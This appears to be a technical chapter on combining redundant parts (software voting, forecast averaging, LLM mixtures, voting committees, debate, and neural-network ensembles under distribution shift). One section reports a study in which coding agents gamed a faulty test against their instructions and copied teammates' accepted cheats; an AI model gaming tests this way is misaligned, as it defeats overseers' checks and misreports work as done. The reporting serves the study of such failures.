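Splitting a budget among three programs and having them vote is better than spending it all on one program if voting reduces failures by a larger factor than tripling one program's budget would. In the experiment with 27 student programs, voting reduced failures 19-fold on average, so one program would be better only if tripling its budget reduced its failures more than 19-fold.

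The figures from the NASA-led repetition of that experiment are less encouraging. Littlewood and colleagues calculated the benefit of voting under each of its six test conditions, which differed in the state of the aircraft's sensors.

| Failure rate of one program | Reduction from a vote among three |
|---|---|
| 0.004% | 2-fold |
| 0.007% | 4-fold |
| 0.008% | 5-fold |
| 0.05% | 3-fold |
| 0.6% | 64-fold |
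| 2.9% | 12-fold |

If a program built with a third of the budget fails three times as often, three such programs outperform a single program in five of the six conditions. If it fails nine times as often, they do so in only two. The better choice therefore depends on how quickly extra work reduces failures, which varies between projects. The first weeks of testing a new program may remove dozens of faults, while another year of testing a mature one may remove hardly any.

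The figures also cast doubt on Hatton's expectation that diversity becomes more valuable as reliability improves. In the NASA data, voting helped least where single programs were already most reliable. Littlewood and colleagues imitated a better development process by removing the worst student programs one at a time. The benefit of voting fell from 19-fold to 7-fold after four removals, but reached 59-fold after ten. They acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to answer this question, and conclude that nobody can reliably predict which trend a project will follow.

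The student data also illustrate how much a better process can achieve without voting. With the twelve worst programs removed, the remaining fifteen failed on average 31 times each in a million tests, while a vote among three programs from the full group failed 37 times. A manager who could reliably produce programs like those fifteen would therefore do slightly better with one of them than with a vote among three from the original process.

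Good quality control and diversity can work together, however. Bishop considers the chance that at least two of three programs contain no faults. If each program has a 50% chance of being fault-free, the chance that at least two are is also 50%, so the extra programs add nothing on this measure. If each has a 90% chance, it rises to 97%. These figures assume that faults in one program don't make faults in the others more likely, so they are optimistic for programs that share a specification.

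Boeing used one version of the application software on the 777, but Airbus, according to Bishop, has used pairs of different computers that check each other. If the computers in a pair disagree by too much, that pair shuts down and another pair with a different mix of software takes over.

### When a worse part improves an average

For forecasts and other numerical estimates, a simple rule gives the point at which a second part stops being worth having. Suppose a good forecaster's errors have a variance of 1, a worse forecaster's errors have a variance of b, and the correlation between them is r. If neither tends to be too high or too low, the average of the two forecasts has

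error variance = (1 + b + 2r√b) / 4

The average beats the good forecaster alone if this is less than 1, which means that b + 2r√b must be less than 3. Solving for b gives

b < (√(r² + 3) − r)²

| Correlation | Worst partner that still helps (b) | Error variance with an equally good partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

Averaging a forecaster whose error variance is 1 with one whose error variance is 2 helps if their errors are independent, because the average has an error variance of 0.75. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance rises to 1.10, which is worse than using the first forecaster alone. The more correlated the errors are, the closer the second forecaster must be to the first in accuracy for averaging to help.

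The last column shows the most that adding an equally accurate second forecaster can reduce the error variance. When the two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the reduction is 10%. If the same money could reduce the first forecaster's error variance by more than that, it would be better spent there, even though averaging helps.

Equal weighting is a strict test of whether a worse forecaster helps. Someone who knows the variances and the correlation can give the worse forecaster less weight, and then any partner with b below 1/r² reduces the error variance. At a correlation of 0.5, this raises the limit on b from 1.7 to 4. The gain may be small, though. The partner with twice the variance would get a weight of about 18% and reduce the error variance by 5%.

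One can also ask the good forecaster to try again. If each attempt has a variance of 1 and the errors of two attempts have a correlation of 0.8, their average has a variance of 0.90. Averaging the first attempt with a different forecaster's, whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with it, beats this only if the second forecaster's variance is below 1.4. The limit is 1.7 when the goal is only to beat a single attempt. This comparison matters for language models because they usually give a somewhat different answer each time.

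Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, made the comparison using a method in which several models answer a request and another model merges their answers. Their six open models were very unequal in quality. An AI judge compared the results with reference answers, and the score is the percentage of comparisons won, adjusted for answer length.

| Source of the answers | Score |
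|---|---|
| One answer from the weakest model | 25.4 |
| One answer from the best model | 53.1 |
| One answer from each of six models, merged | 59.1 |
| Six answers from the best model, merged | 65.7 |

The mixture beat a single answer from its best member, so without the last row, mixing models would have looked like a success. Most of the improvement came from merging several answers, and the best model could supply better answers than its partners. The averaging rule applies only loosely here because the merging model rewrites the answers instead of averaging them, but the trade-off between quality and variety is the same.

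Li and colleagues then ran a test more favorable to mixtures, trying 13 combinations of three small models with different strengths, in general knowledge, code and mathematics. In each subject, merging six answers from the best specialist beat every mixture when the same model did the merging. In code and mathematics, even a single answer from the specialist beat every mixture. On code, for example, the best mixture scored 47.0%, while the coding model alone scored 49.5%.

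Yang and colleagues found that mixed teams did much better than uniform ones, but they compared the mixture with the average of its members, while Li and colleagues compared it with the best member. The two sets of results are compatible because a mixture can easily beat the average of its members and still do worse than the best one. In the study of AI-written programs by Nogueira and colleagues, the best pair of models also did not beat the best single model.

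Comparing mixtures with the best model requires knowing which model is best. Li and colleagues also built a test that combined all three subjects, so that no single model was best at everything. On that test, two of the mixtures beat repeated answers from one model, by 0.17 and 0.35 percentage points. The advantage could be larger when the models are closer in quality or when nobody can tell in advance which one suits a question. If a few hundred test questions can identify a clear winner, several answers from that model are the stronger choice.

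## Combine the parts without adding a new common weakness

Six answers have to be combined into a single decision, whether they all come from one model or one comes from each of six. The *combiner* may be a voting circuit, a switch, a formula or a discussion. Every part's output passes through it, so a fault there can make the whole system fail, however different the parts are. The choice of combiner also determines how much of the parts' information affects the decision.

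| Way to combine | What it needs | What it wastes | How it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Answers that can be matched, from parts that are usually right | A correct minority | Most parts make the same mistake |
| Another threshold | The cost and frequency of each kind of error | How sure each part is | The costs or the mix of cases change |
| Average | Numbers on a common scale | The best part's advantage | Errors all point one way, or one value is absurd |
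| Switch to a backup | A reliable sign that the active part has failed | The backup's answer until then | Nobody notices the failure, or the switch sticks |
| Discussion, then a decision | Members who share what only they know | Independent first opinions | Members copy a mistake |

### Voters and switches as weak points

In the first section's example, three units that each fail 1% of the time, independently, produce a majority vote that fails 0.03% of the time. That figure holds only if the voter never fails. If the voter fails 0.1% of the time, the total rises to 0.13%, and the voter causes about three-quarters of the failures. If the voter fails as often as a unit does, the system fails slightly more often than a single unit would.

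Engineers can install three voters too, but this only moves the weak point to whatever acts on their answers. It also helps to keep the voter simple enough that engineers can test it far more thoroughly than the units. A voter that compares numbers needs a tolerance, because two correct programs may round differently. If the tolerance is too narrow, healthy units seem to disagree, and if it is too wide, a faulty unit can go unnoticed.

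A backup depends on its switch in the same way. If each of two units fails with probability Q, independently, and the switch detects a failure and changes over with probability s, then

probability that the system fails = Q × (1 − s(1 − Q))

With Q at 1%, a two-unit system fails 0.01% of the time if the switch is perfect and 0.06% of the time if the switch works 95% of the time. Adding a third unit behind a second switch of the same quality lowers the failure rate only from 0.06% to 0.05%, so improving the switch would help more.

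A switch that hands over to a backup can detect a silent unit more easily than one that gives plausible wrong answers. Ariane 5's main computer treated the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data. Even a perfect switch is useless if the backup has the same flaw, as happened in British air traffic control in 2023. Running both units all the time and comparing their outputs gives an earlier warning, though a disagreement doesn't show which unit is wrong.

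### How a vote loses correct answers

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models 305 legal questions with four options each in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* The models averaged 0.746, and the best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. A majority vote among all 15 scored 0.843, above the average but below each of the top four models. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer.

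These figures imply that the vote got 48 questions wrong. On five of them, no model was right, so no way of choosing among the answers could have helped. On the other 43, a minority of the models had the right answer but were outvoted.

On 22 of those 43 questions, at most three models were right. At least 12 votes therefore went to the three wrong options, so one of them must have received at least four votes and beaten the right answer. On the other 21 questions, between four and seven models were right, and the right answer could have won or tied if the wrong votes had been spread across the three wrong options. But Manrique and colleagues found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

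The paper concludes that the group "knows" the answers but that no unsupervised rule can recover them. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but this is weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems. If 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75¹⁵, or 98.7%, of questions, and the difficulty would be knowing whom to believe. A few questions were also unfair because they depended on a document the models didn't have or on a recent court ruling.

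A combiner that uses each model's record can do better than one that counts every vote equally. At the least, it could give all the weight to the best model and score 0.905. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) learned weights for 15 models from their probability estimates on 160 forecasting questions. On 94 later questions, the weighted combination had a lower squared error than any single model or simple rule, including the mean and the median. A neural network did no better than logistic regression, a simple weighted formula, so most of the benefit came from the weights.

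Learned weights are only as reliable as the past results used to set them. Leading commercial models seemed 35.8% better than small ones on Douven's original questions, but only 8.9% better on questions settled after every model's training data ended. This suggests that some models had already seen the answers to the older questions. Douven's weights came from those older questions and still worked, but a designer should learn weights from cases that no model could have memorised.

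### How many approvals to require

A majority vote treats a false acceptance and a false rejection as equally bad. If a committee of AI agents decides whether to release new software, accepting a dangerous bug may cost far more than sending back good code. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, express the balance as a single number:

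κ = (share of bad cases × cost of accepting one) / (share of good cases × cost of rejecting one)

expected loss = fraction of good cases rejected + κ × fraction of bad cases accepted

If one change in ten is bad, and accepting a bad change does 36 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, then κ is 0.1 × 36 / 0.9 = 4. The table applies the formula to five independent reviewers who each approve 80% of good changes and 25% of bad ones.

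| Approvals needed | Good cases rejected | Bad cases accepted | Loss if κ = 1 | Loss if κ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 76% | 0.76 | 3.05 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 37% | 0.37 | 1.48 |
| 3 | 6% | 10% | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 26% | 1.6% | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 67% | 0.1% | 0.67 | 0.68 |

A simple majority is best when κ is 1, but four approvals are best when κ is 4. If missing a good case is the worse error, as when a company screens early ideas, the best threshold can be lower than a majority.

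Li and Hai tested this on 174,384 votes by 28 language models. The models judged whether evidence supported a claim, whether a mathematical solution was right, whether a program worked, and whether an answer was true. Li and Hai chose thresholds on half the items and measured the loss on the other half, for values of κ from 0.25 to 4.

| How the threshold was chosen | Average loss (× 100) |
|---|---|
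| Always a majority | 60.25 |
| From costs, assuming independent errors | 52.50 |
| From costs and measured correlations | 50.77 |

Accounting for costs produced 82% of the improvement. Also modelling the correlations changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases but reduced the loss by only another 3%. A designer with limited time should therefore work out the costs first.

No threshold can remove the errors that the models share. In Li and Hai's model of equally accurate voters,

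error rate of a very large majority = Φ(−z / √ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the voters' underlying leanings, Φ is the normal distribution function, and z is the value at which Φ equals one voter's accuracy (0.84 for 80%). Pairs of open models from different families had a ρ of about 0.6 on average. At that correlation, if each voter is wrong 20% of the time, the majority is still wrong 14% of the time even with an unlimited number of voters. Repeated votes from one model had a median ρ of 1.00, and taking the majority of three votes gained almost nothing.

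Correlated errors can make unanimous approval a worse sign than a split vote. Suppose half of all proposals are good, and each of five reviewers independently approves 80% of the good ones. A fifth of the bad proposals contain a flaw that all five reviewers miss, and each reviewer independently approves 5% of the other bad proposals. A proposal with four approvals is then almost certainly good, while one with five has a 62% chance of being good. This can happen only if errors are more strongly correlated on bad cases than on good ones. In Li and Hai's data the two average correlations were nearly equal, at 0.60 and 0.58, so unanimity isn't suspicious in general, though it could be for a particular committee.

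### Averaging estimates

Averaging does not require deciding which part is right, but one absurd value can ruin the result. The estimates 9, 10, 11 and 1,000 have a mean of 257.5 and a median of 10.5. The median is safer if a sensor might break, but neither removes an error that all the estimates share.

The Fermi questions mentioned earlier show how large the shared part can be. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* asked 15 open models 529 such questions about 350 times each and averaged the answers on a logarithmic scale, so that an estimate ten times too high would cancel one ten times too low. Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%. If the answers had been equally far off but as likely to be too high as too low on each question, averaging would have reduced the error by at least 74%. About 91% of the variance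 in a model's errors was common to all its answers to a question, so averaging thirty answers reduced squared error only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent ones would.

Mixing five models of similar accuracy gave 6.6% less error than teams made from each model alone. But none of 4,928 mixtures beat a team made only of the most accurate model. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's answers more varied, changed the error by at most about 1%.

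Reducing the shared error requires outside information. Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover typically near two million. A correction fitted to questions with known answers increased the benefit of combining thirty answers from 1.5% to 4.3%. It removed the models' overall bias but not their errors on particular questions. The models were small or medium-sized and ran without extended reasoning, so the percentages may differ for stronger systems.

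### Debate and the loss of variety

People in a discussion can correct one another's mistakes or copy them, and so can AI agents. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how much variety remains in a team's answers after debate. The title refers to Ringelmann's finding that people pulling on a rope contribute less each as the group grows. Each agent first answered alone, then saw its teammates' answers and revised its own, twice. The results fitted the formula

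effective number = N / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

where N is the number of agents, and c and β are estimated from the data. If β is zero, this is the earlier formula for the effective number with c as the correlation, so the ceiling is 1/c. In debates β was zero or close to it on all three tests.

| Test | Ceiling for copies of one model | Ceiling for a mix of three model families |
|---|---|---|
| College-level multiple choice | 1.2 | 1.9 |
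| Arithmetic word problems | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Graduate-level science | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Mixing families raised the maximum effective team size by about half, but even an unlimited mixed team was equivalent to fewer than three independent members. These figures measure the variety of answers, not their accuracy, so a team that agreed on the right answer would also have an effective size of one.

On the two multiple-choice tests, copies of the same model already agreed almost completely before they communicated, so debate could do little to reduce their variety. The arithmetic problems are more informative. Thirty agents that rechecked their own work without seeing anyone else's had an effective number of about 6, compared with 1.8 after debate. Rechecking raised accuracy by 18 percentage points and debate by 16, from about 10%. Most of the benefit of debate therefore seems to come from rechecking.

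Bertalanič and Fortuna also modelled how quickly a team converges. If each agent sees k others per round, and each of those holding the most common answer has a chance a of winning it over, then for a team that mostly agrees already

disagreement after t rounds ≈ initial disagreement × (1 − a)^(k × t)

When a is 5%, three rounds with four teammates leave 54% of the initial disagreement, while two rounds with 29 teammates leave 5%. Six rounds with two teammates have about the same effect as three rounds with four, so a designer who wants to preserve variety has to limit the number of rounds multiplied by the number of teammates.

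People can easily mistake agreement after a debate for accuracy. On the Fermi questions, debate reduced the spread of answers within teams of five by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged.

A group can also settle on something its members did not initially prefer. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) paired copies of one model, which scored points when both chose the same one of two words. In one case, single agents preferred one word, but groups of six or more tended towards the other. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word, so running several large groups separately would not have produced more variety. The game had no right answer, and they did not test groups that mixed different models.

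### Facts that only one member knows

Some decisions require communication despite these dangers. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates, Ann and Ben. All four know the same two facts in favour of Ann, and each also knows a different fact in favour of Ben. Without discussion, all four would vote for Ann, although together they know four facts in favour of Ben and only two in favour of Ann.

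*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test of this kind, which the AI developer ran 400 times per model. After discussion, groups of four Claude Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time. So if the facts fit into one agent's instructions, it is better to put them there than to rely on a group of four.

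Agents that believed every lone dissenter would do better on the first test but worse on another, in which Anthropic had an agent make decisions from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, some models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

Merging written answers can also lose ideas that only one member contributed. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) reports that merging several models' answers kept only about a quarter of the good ideas that only one model had contributed.

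### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents that can see one another's work may copy bad behaviour as well as mistakes. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking their instructions. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing the system accept a teammate's cheating, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

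Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly all cheats but left them in the shared record, 34% of the agents that saw one still cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record showed no verdict, compared with 82% if it showed the cheat as accepted.

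Vaid did not test teams of different models, so we don't know whether mixed teams would resist cheating. Individual models reacted differently to the same accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, while the OpenAI models and two open models often copied the cheat. A resistant member might slow the cheat's spread or report it. But Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so a designer can't assume that one developer's models will always resist.

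### A procedure for combining answers

1. Collect an answer from every part before any of them sees another's. Save the reasons and the facts behind each answer too. After a discussion, it is too late to find out how far the parts agreed independently.
2. Use saved answers to cases with known outcomes to compare a majority vote, a cost-based threshold, learned weights and the best single part. Check the winner on new cases.
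3. If the parts hold different facts, have them exchange those facts before they exchange conclusions. Limit the number of teammates and rounds, and keep the discussion only if it beats a vote on the first answers.
4. Report the vote count and the minority's reasons along with the decision, and send costly cases with a serious objection to a person. Don't mark work as accepted in a shared record until it has passed a check that the agents couldn't see.
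5. Test the combiner separately, using inputs chosen to make it fail. Give a voter a tie, a missing answer and an absurd number, and disconnect the active unit to see whether the backup takes over. If the combiner is itself a language model, give it cases in which only one part is right, and count how often it chooses that part's answer.

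## Check machine-learning ensembles on changed data

Results on past cases show how well an ensemble will work only if new cases resemble the old ones. A classifier trained on sharp photographs, for example, may later have to classify images taken in fog. Experiments only partly support the reputation of neural-network ensembles for coping well with this kind of change, called distribution shift.

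### Same network, different random starts

To make a *deep ensemble*, a developer trains the same network several times on the same data. Each run starts from different random weights and takes the training examples in a different random order. The ensemble's output is the average of the members' probabilities, so if three members give "cat" 90%, 80% and 40%, the ensemble gives it 70%. Training and running five members takes five times as much computation as training and running one.

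A large network has far more adjustable weights than the training data can determine, so each training run ends with different weights. Every run has to fit the same examples, so the ensemble's members give similar answers on cases like those examples. Training does not determine the answer for a picture unlike any of the examples, so the members may disagree on it.

In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) measured disagreement among ensemble members trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their measure is zero when all members give the same probabilities. It averaged 0.04 on ordinary test photographs, 0.18 on badly corrupted ones, and 0.28 on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. High disagreement can therefore be a warning that a case is unfamiliar.

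Two early papers made deep ensembles popular. In 2017 Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reported that these ensembles are well *calibrated*, meaning answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues found them less overconfident on shifted data than other methods. Many researchers credited these results to the differences between ensemble members.

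### The larger single network

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested that explanation in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* by comparing ensembles with larger single networks. Four copies of a standard network had almost the same error in their predicted probabilities as one wider network, both on CIFAR-10 and on a newer set of photographs collected in the same way. Ensembling and widening also tended to help on the same images, and their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one.

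Another test is whether ensembles are more robust than their ordinary accuracy would predict. Suppose that single networks with 90% and 94% accuracy on ordinary images score 70% and 78% on shifted ones. Each extra point of ordinary accuracy then adds two points under shift, so a model with 95% should score 80%. An ensemble with 95% ordinary accuracy that scores 80% under shift is simply a better model, while one that scores 84% has some extra robustness. In tests on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, ensembles followed the same trend as single networks, including ensembles that mixed different network designs.

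Disagreement among an ensemble's members also turned out to be a less distinctive warning of shifted data than it seemed. Members disagree more on shifted images, but each member is also less sure of its own answer on them. When Abe and colleagues compared images on which the members were equally unsure, disagreement was almost the same for ordinary and shifted images. They still regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network, since training one large network to match an ensemble is not always easy.

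Training members to differ more can improve ensembles of small networks, but it often worsens ensembles of large ones. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 ensembles with various rewards or penalties for disagreement. Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. It worsened 61% of 134 ensembles of large networks and had no significant effect on another 29%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 71.5% without a reward to 71.1% with a moderate one and 70.2% with a strong one. Results on shifted images followed the same pattern.

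Large networks have less to gain from diversity because they are already right and confident about most images. If three members each give the correct answer a probability of 98%, they can become more diverse only if at least one becomes less sure. Lowering one to 50% reduces the average to 82%. The other members can't cancel out this loss, as they could in a numerical forecast, because no probability can go above 100%. Small networks make more mistakes, so they benefit more when their members make different ones.

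Abe and colleagues also formed more than 1,000 ensembles from networks they had already trained. When the members were equally good, ensembles that mixed designs did slightly better than ensembles that used copies of one design. But choosing better members helped far more, even though the best networks gave very similar predictions.

### Cheap ensembles that collapse into one model

Deep ensembles take a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for imitations that share most of their weights. In *BatchEnsemble*, all members use one set of weights, and each member rescales them with a few factors of its own. *MC Dropout* runs a single network several times, switching off randomly chosen units each time. Zamyatin and colleagues compared both with a true ensemble on ordinary photographs and on photographs corrupted at the most severe of five levels. Calibration error is the average gap,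 in percentage points, between confidence and accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, corrupted | Calibration error, ordinary | Calibration error, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 55.8% | 3.4 | 32.3 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 57.5% | 0.7 | 20.6 |
| MC Dropout | 93.6% | 57.8% | 2.1 | 25.1 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 54.7% | 3.2 | 30.8 |

The deep ensemble removed about 19% of the single network's errors on ordinary images but only 4% on corrupted ones. Its members evidently shared most of the mistakes that corruption caused. The ensemble improved calibration more, but on corrupted images its stated confidence still differed from its accuracy by 21 points, so a user who trusted that confidence would often be misled.

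BatchEnsemble did about as well as a single network because its members were practically the same model. Their disagreement was 0.002 on ordinary images and 0.008 on corrupted ones, about a twentieth of the deep ensemble's. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, the members' weights were also nearly identical. Zamyatin and colleagues trained fairly small networks for a short time, and the original BatchEnsemble paper had reported better results with larger networks.

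*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (Anumasa, Shah and colleagues, 2026) explains how such a collapse happens in another low-compute design. The developer freezes one trained network and attaches several small output layers, or *heads*, to it. All the heads are trained on the same features and correct answers, with the same training goal, so they tend to end up making the same predictions even when their initial weights are random and different.

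Sharing weights does not always cause a collapse. In *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (Şuteu and Şerban, 2026), the members share one network but give different importance to its features. A setting controls how far they specialise, from every member using every feature to each feature being used by only one member. The table gives results for four members on ordinary images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Şuteu and Şerban took the figures for the other methods from an earlier study.

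| Network and method | Weights (millions) | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, single | 24 | 78.3% | 8.9 |
| ResNet-50, deep ensemble | 95 | 80.9% | 2.6 |
| ResNet-50, BatchEnsemble | 24 | 66.6% | 18.2 |
| ResNet-50, adjustable sharing | 24 | 80.8% | 1.6 |
| WideResNet, single | 37 | 80.3% | 15.6 |
| WideResNet, deep ensemble | 146 | 82.5% | 22.9 |
| WideResNet, BatchEnsemble | 37 | 82.3% | 13.0 |
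| WideResNet, adjustable sharing | 37 | 84.4% | 5.1 |

The deep ensemble of WideResNets was more accurate than a single WideResNet but worse calibrated. Overconfidence alone can't explain its 22.9-point gap between confidence and accuracy, because a model that is right 82.5% of the time and always assigns 100% confidence is overconfident by only 17.5 points. The ensemble must have been underconfident on some images. Averaging tends to lower confidence, which corrects overconfidence but worsens underconfidence.

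The table also allows a rough test of the larger-network objection, since four ResNet-50s need about as much computation per image as one WideResNet. Their accuracy was almost equal, at 80.9% and 80.3%, but the ensemble was much better calibrated. A larger network can therefore match an ensemble's accuracy and still need separate calibration.

The adjustable method's calibration error stayed almost flat as corruption increased. The method was weaker at detecting that an object was unfamiliar. On ImageNet, it ranked an unfamiliar image as more suspicious than a familiar one 78% of the time in the harder tests, compared with 79% for a single network and 80% for a deep ensemble. Şuteu and Şerban expected this weakness. A blurred image of a dog still has features that the shared network detects, so ensemble members that weigh them differently can disagree usefully, but detecting an unfamiliar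 object may require features that the shared network never learned.

In *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers*, Gabetni, Curci and colleagues (2025) built an ensemble by removing different components from copies of one trained vision model and fusing what remained. It took about 1.07 times as long to run as a single network, while a deep ensemble of three took almost three times as long. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 80.9%, compared with 80.7% for the single network and 82.2% for the deep ensemble. It was the best at ranking unfamiliar images as more suspicious than familiar ones, scoring 86.3% compared with 85.5% for the deep ensemble.

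But a single network pruned in a similar way scored 85.7% on the same ranking test, above the deep ensemble. On CIFAR-100 it scored 89.8%, slightly more than the fused ensemble's 89.4%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from choosing which components to remove, and little from having several members.

### Cows on a beach

Suppose the training photographs show 500 cows, all on grass, and 500 camels, all on sand. A rule based on the animal and a rule based only on the background both fit every photograph. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses a similar example of *underspecified* data, which give no reason to prefer one rule over the other.

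The training method may still favour one feature. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) attributes many such errors to *simplicity bias*, the tendency of ordinary training to rely on the simplest feature that works. A patch of green is simpler than the shape of a cow, so all five members of a deep ensemble may learn to recognise grass, even if they start from different random weights.

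If each member then gives a photograph of a cow on a beach a 2% chance of showing a cow, the average is also 2%. The ensemble is confident and wrong, and because its members agree, the user can't detect the error by looking for disagreement. If the user moves to a coastal farm and such photographs rise from 1% of the total to 40%, so does the error rate, as it would for a single network. Testing on more photographs of cows on grass would not reveal the problem.

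Now suppose one of the five members has learned to recognize cows by their shape and assigns 98% probability to the right answer. The average rises only to (0.98 + 4 × 0.02) / 5, or 21%, so the ensemble is still wrong. But the members now disagree sharply, and the system can use that disagreement as a signal to send the photograph to a person.

Lee and colleagues describe a similar medical case. In one set of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin chest drain to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain, and it then does worse on patients who have not yet been treated.

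### Training members to disagree on new data

Two methods from 2022 look for the overlooked rule by using photographs from the new setting that nobody has labelled. D-BAT, the method of Pagliardini and colleagues, trains the networks one after another:

1. Train the first network in the usual way.
2. Collect unlabelled photographs from the new setting, such as animals on a beach.
3. Train a second network to give the right answers on the labelled photographs and to disagree with the first on the unlabelled ones.
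4. Average the two networks' outputs, or label a few new photographs and keep the network that does better on them.

In step 3, the second network minimises

error on labelled data + α × average of −log(probability that the two networks give different answers)

where α sets the strength of the pressure to disagree. Suppose the first network gives "camel" 98% for a cow on a beach. If the second does the same, the probability of different answers is 2 × 0.98 × 0.02, or 3.9%, and the penalty is 3.2. If the second gives "cow" 98%, the probability is 96% and the penalty is only 0.04. The second network can't get this lower penalty by looking at the background, because that would make it agree with the first. It has to find another feature that also fits the labelled photographs, such as the animal's shape.

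DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues, trains two or more heads of one network at the same time. Each head is trained to fit the labelled photographs and to give answers on the unlabelled ones that are statistically independent of the other heads' answers. Lee and colleagues chose independence over complete disagreement because a head can always give the opposite of another head's answer while using the same feature. If the unlabelled photographs show cows and camels equally often on grass and sand, a head that uses the animal and one that uses the background give the same answer on half of them, as independent heads should. An optional penalty stops a head from giving the same answer for every photograph.

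The developer then labels the few photographs on which the heads disagree most and keeps the head that classifies the most of them correctly. One photograph of a cow in a desert can be enough. DivDis therefore uses variety to search for a good model, but the final system contains only that model. In tests where the shortcut fitted every training example, DivDis did better with four labels from the new setting than two other methods did with 128.

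Both methods need at least one rule that is right in both the old setting and the new one. The unlabelled photographs must also include cases where the rules give different answers. If they too show only cows on grass, training the models to disagree pushes them away from the correct answers and can only add errors. This may be why Abe and colleagues found that encouraging disagreement did harm, while D-BAT and DivDis showed benefits. Abe and colleagues rewarded disagreement on the training images, most of which the networks already classified correctly. In their review of earlier work, large gains appeared only with small networks or extra data.

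Even suitable photographs don't guarantee a useful difference. Suppose four new photographs show a cow, a cow, a camel and a camel.

| Photograph | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | Cow | Cow |
| Cow | Camel | Camel |
| Camel | Cow | Camel |
| Camel | Camel | Cow |

The heads' answers are independent, and each head gives both labels equally often, so they meet all of DivDis's requirements on new data. But each is right only half the time, so labelling the photographs would only show that neither is useful. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023; "OOD" means out-of-distribution) proves that this problem can persist even with as many different models as there are new photographs. Success also depends on which features a network tends to learn. In the paper's experiments, results changed greatly with the network's design and earlier training, and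 the best choice depended on the unlabelled data.

A developer with no photographs from the new setting can try to imitate the change. Anumasa and colleagues blurred some of their training images and trained the heads to be right on clear images and to disagree on blurred ones. They chose blur after measuring the uncertainty of five separately trained networks on images altered in various ways. Strong blur raised the measured uncertainty from 0.08 to 0.75, while rotating the images by 90 degrees raised it only to 0.10.

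One study used satellite images and networks designed for low-power devices. Three networks with five heads each recognised unfamiliar images at least as well as a deep ensemble of five networks on two test sets, with 40% fewer runs of a full network. The system still used three separate networks, so the result doesn't show that heads on one network can replace a true ensemble.

### Perturb-and-correct and robust satisficing

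Two methods from 2026 start from already trained models. *Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) makes many ensemble members from one network. For each member, it randomly changes the weights in one layer, then adjusts the next layer so that that layer's output on a sample of training data stays almost the same.

The members can still differ on other data. If grass and the shape of a cow always appear together in the sample, a member that gives grass a weight of 0.9 and the shape 0.1 produces the same total as one that gives them 0.7 and 0.3. On a beach, where only the shape is present, the first produces 0.1 and the second 0.3. But if the original network had never learned to detect the shape, these changes would be unlikely to create that ability.

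On CIFAR-10, Quint's method was slightly better than a deep ensemble of five at recognising unfamiliar images but less accurate, at 95.6% compared with 96.6%. It is much faster to train. Training the original network took 8,010 seconds and adding the members took about 100 more, while training 50 separate networks would take about 400,000. Running 50 members takes about the same computation either way.

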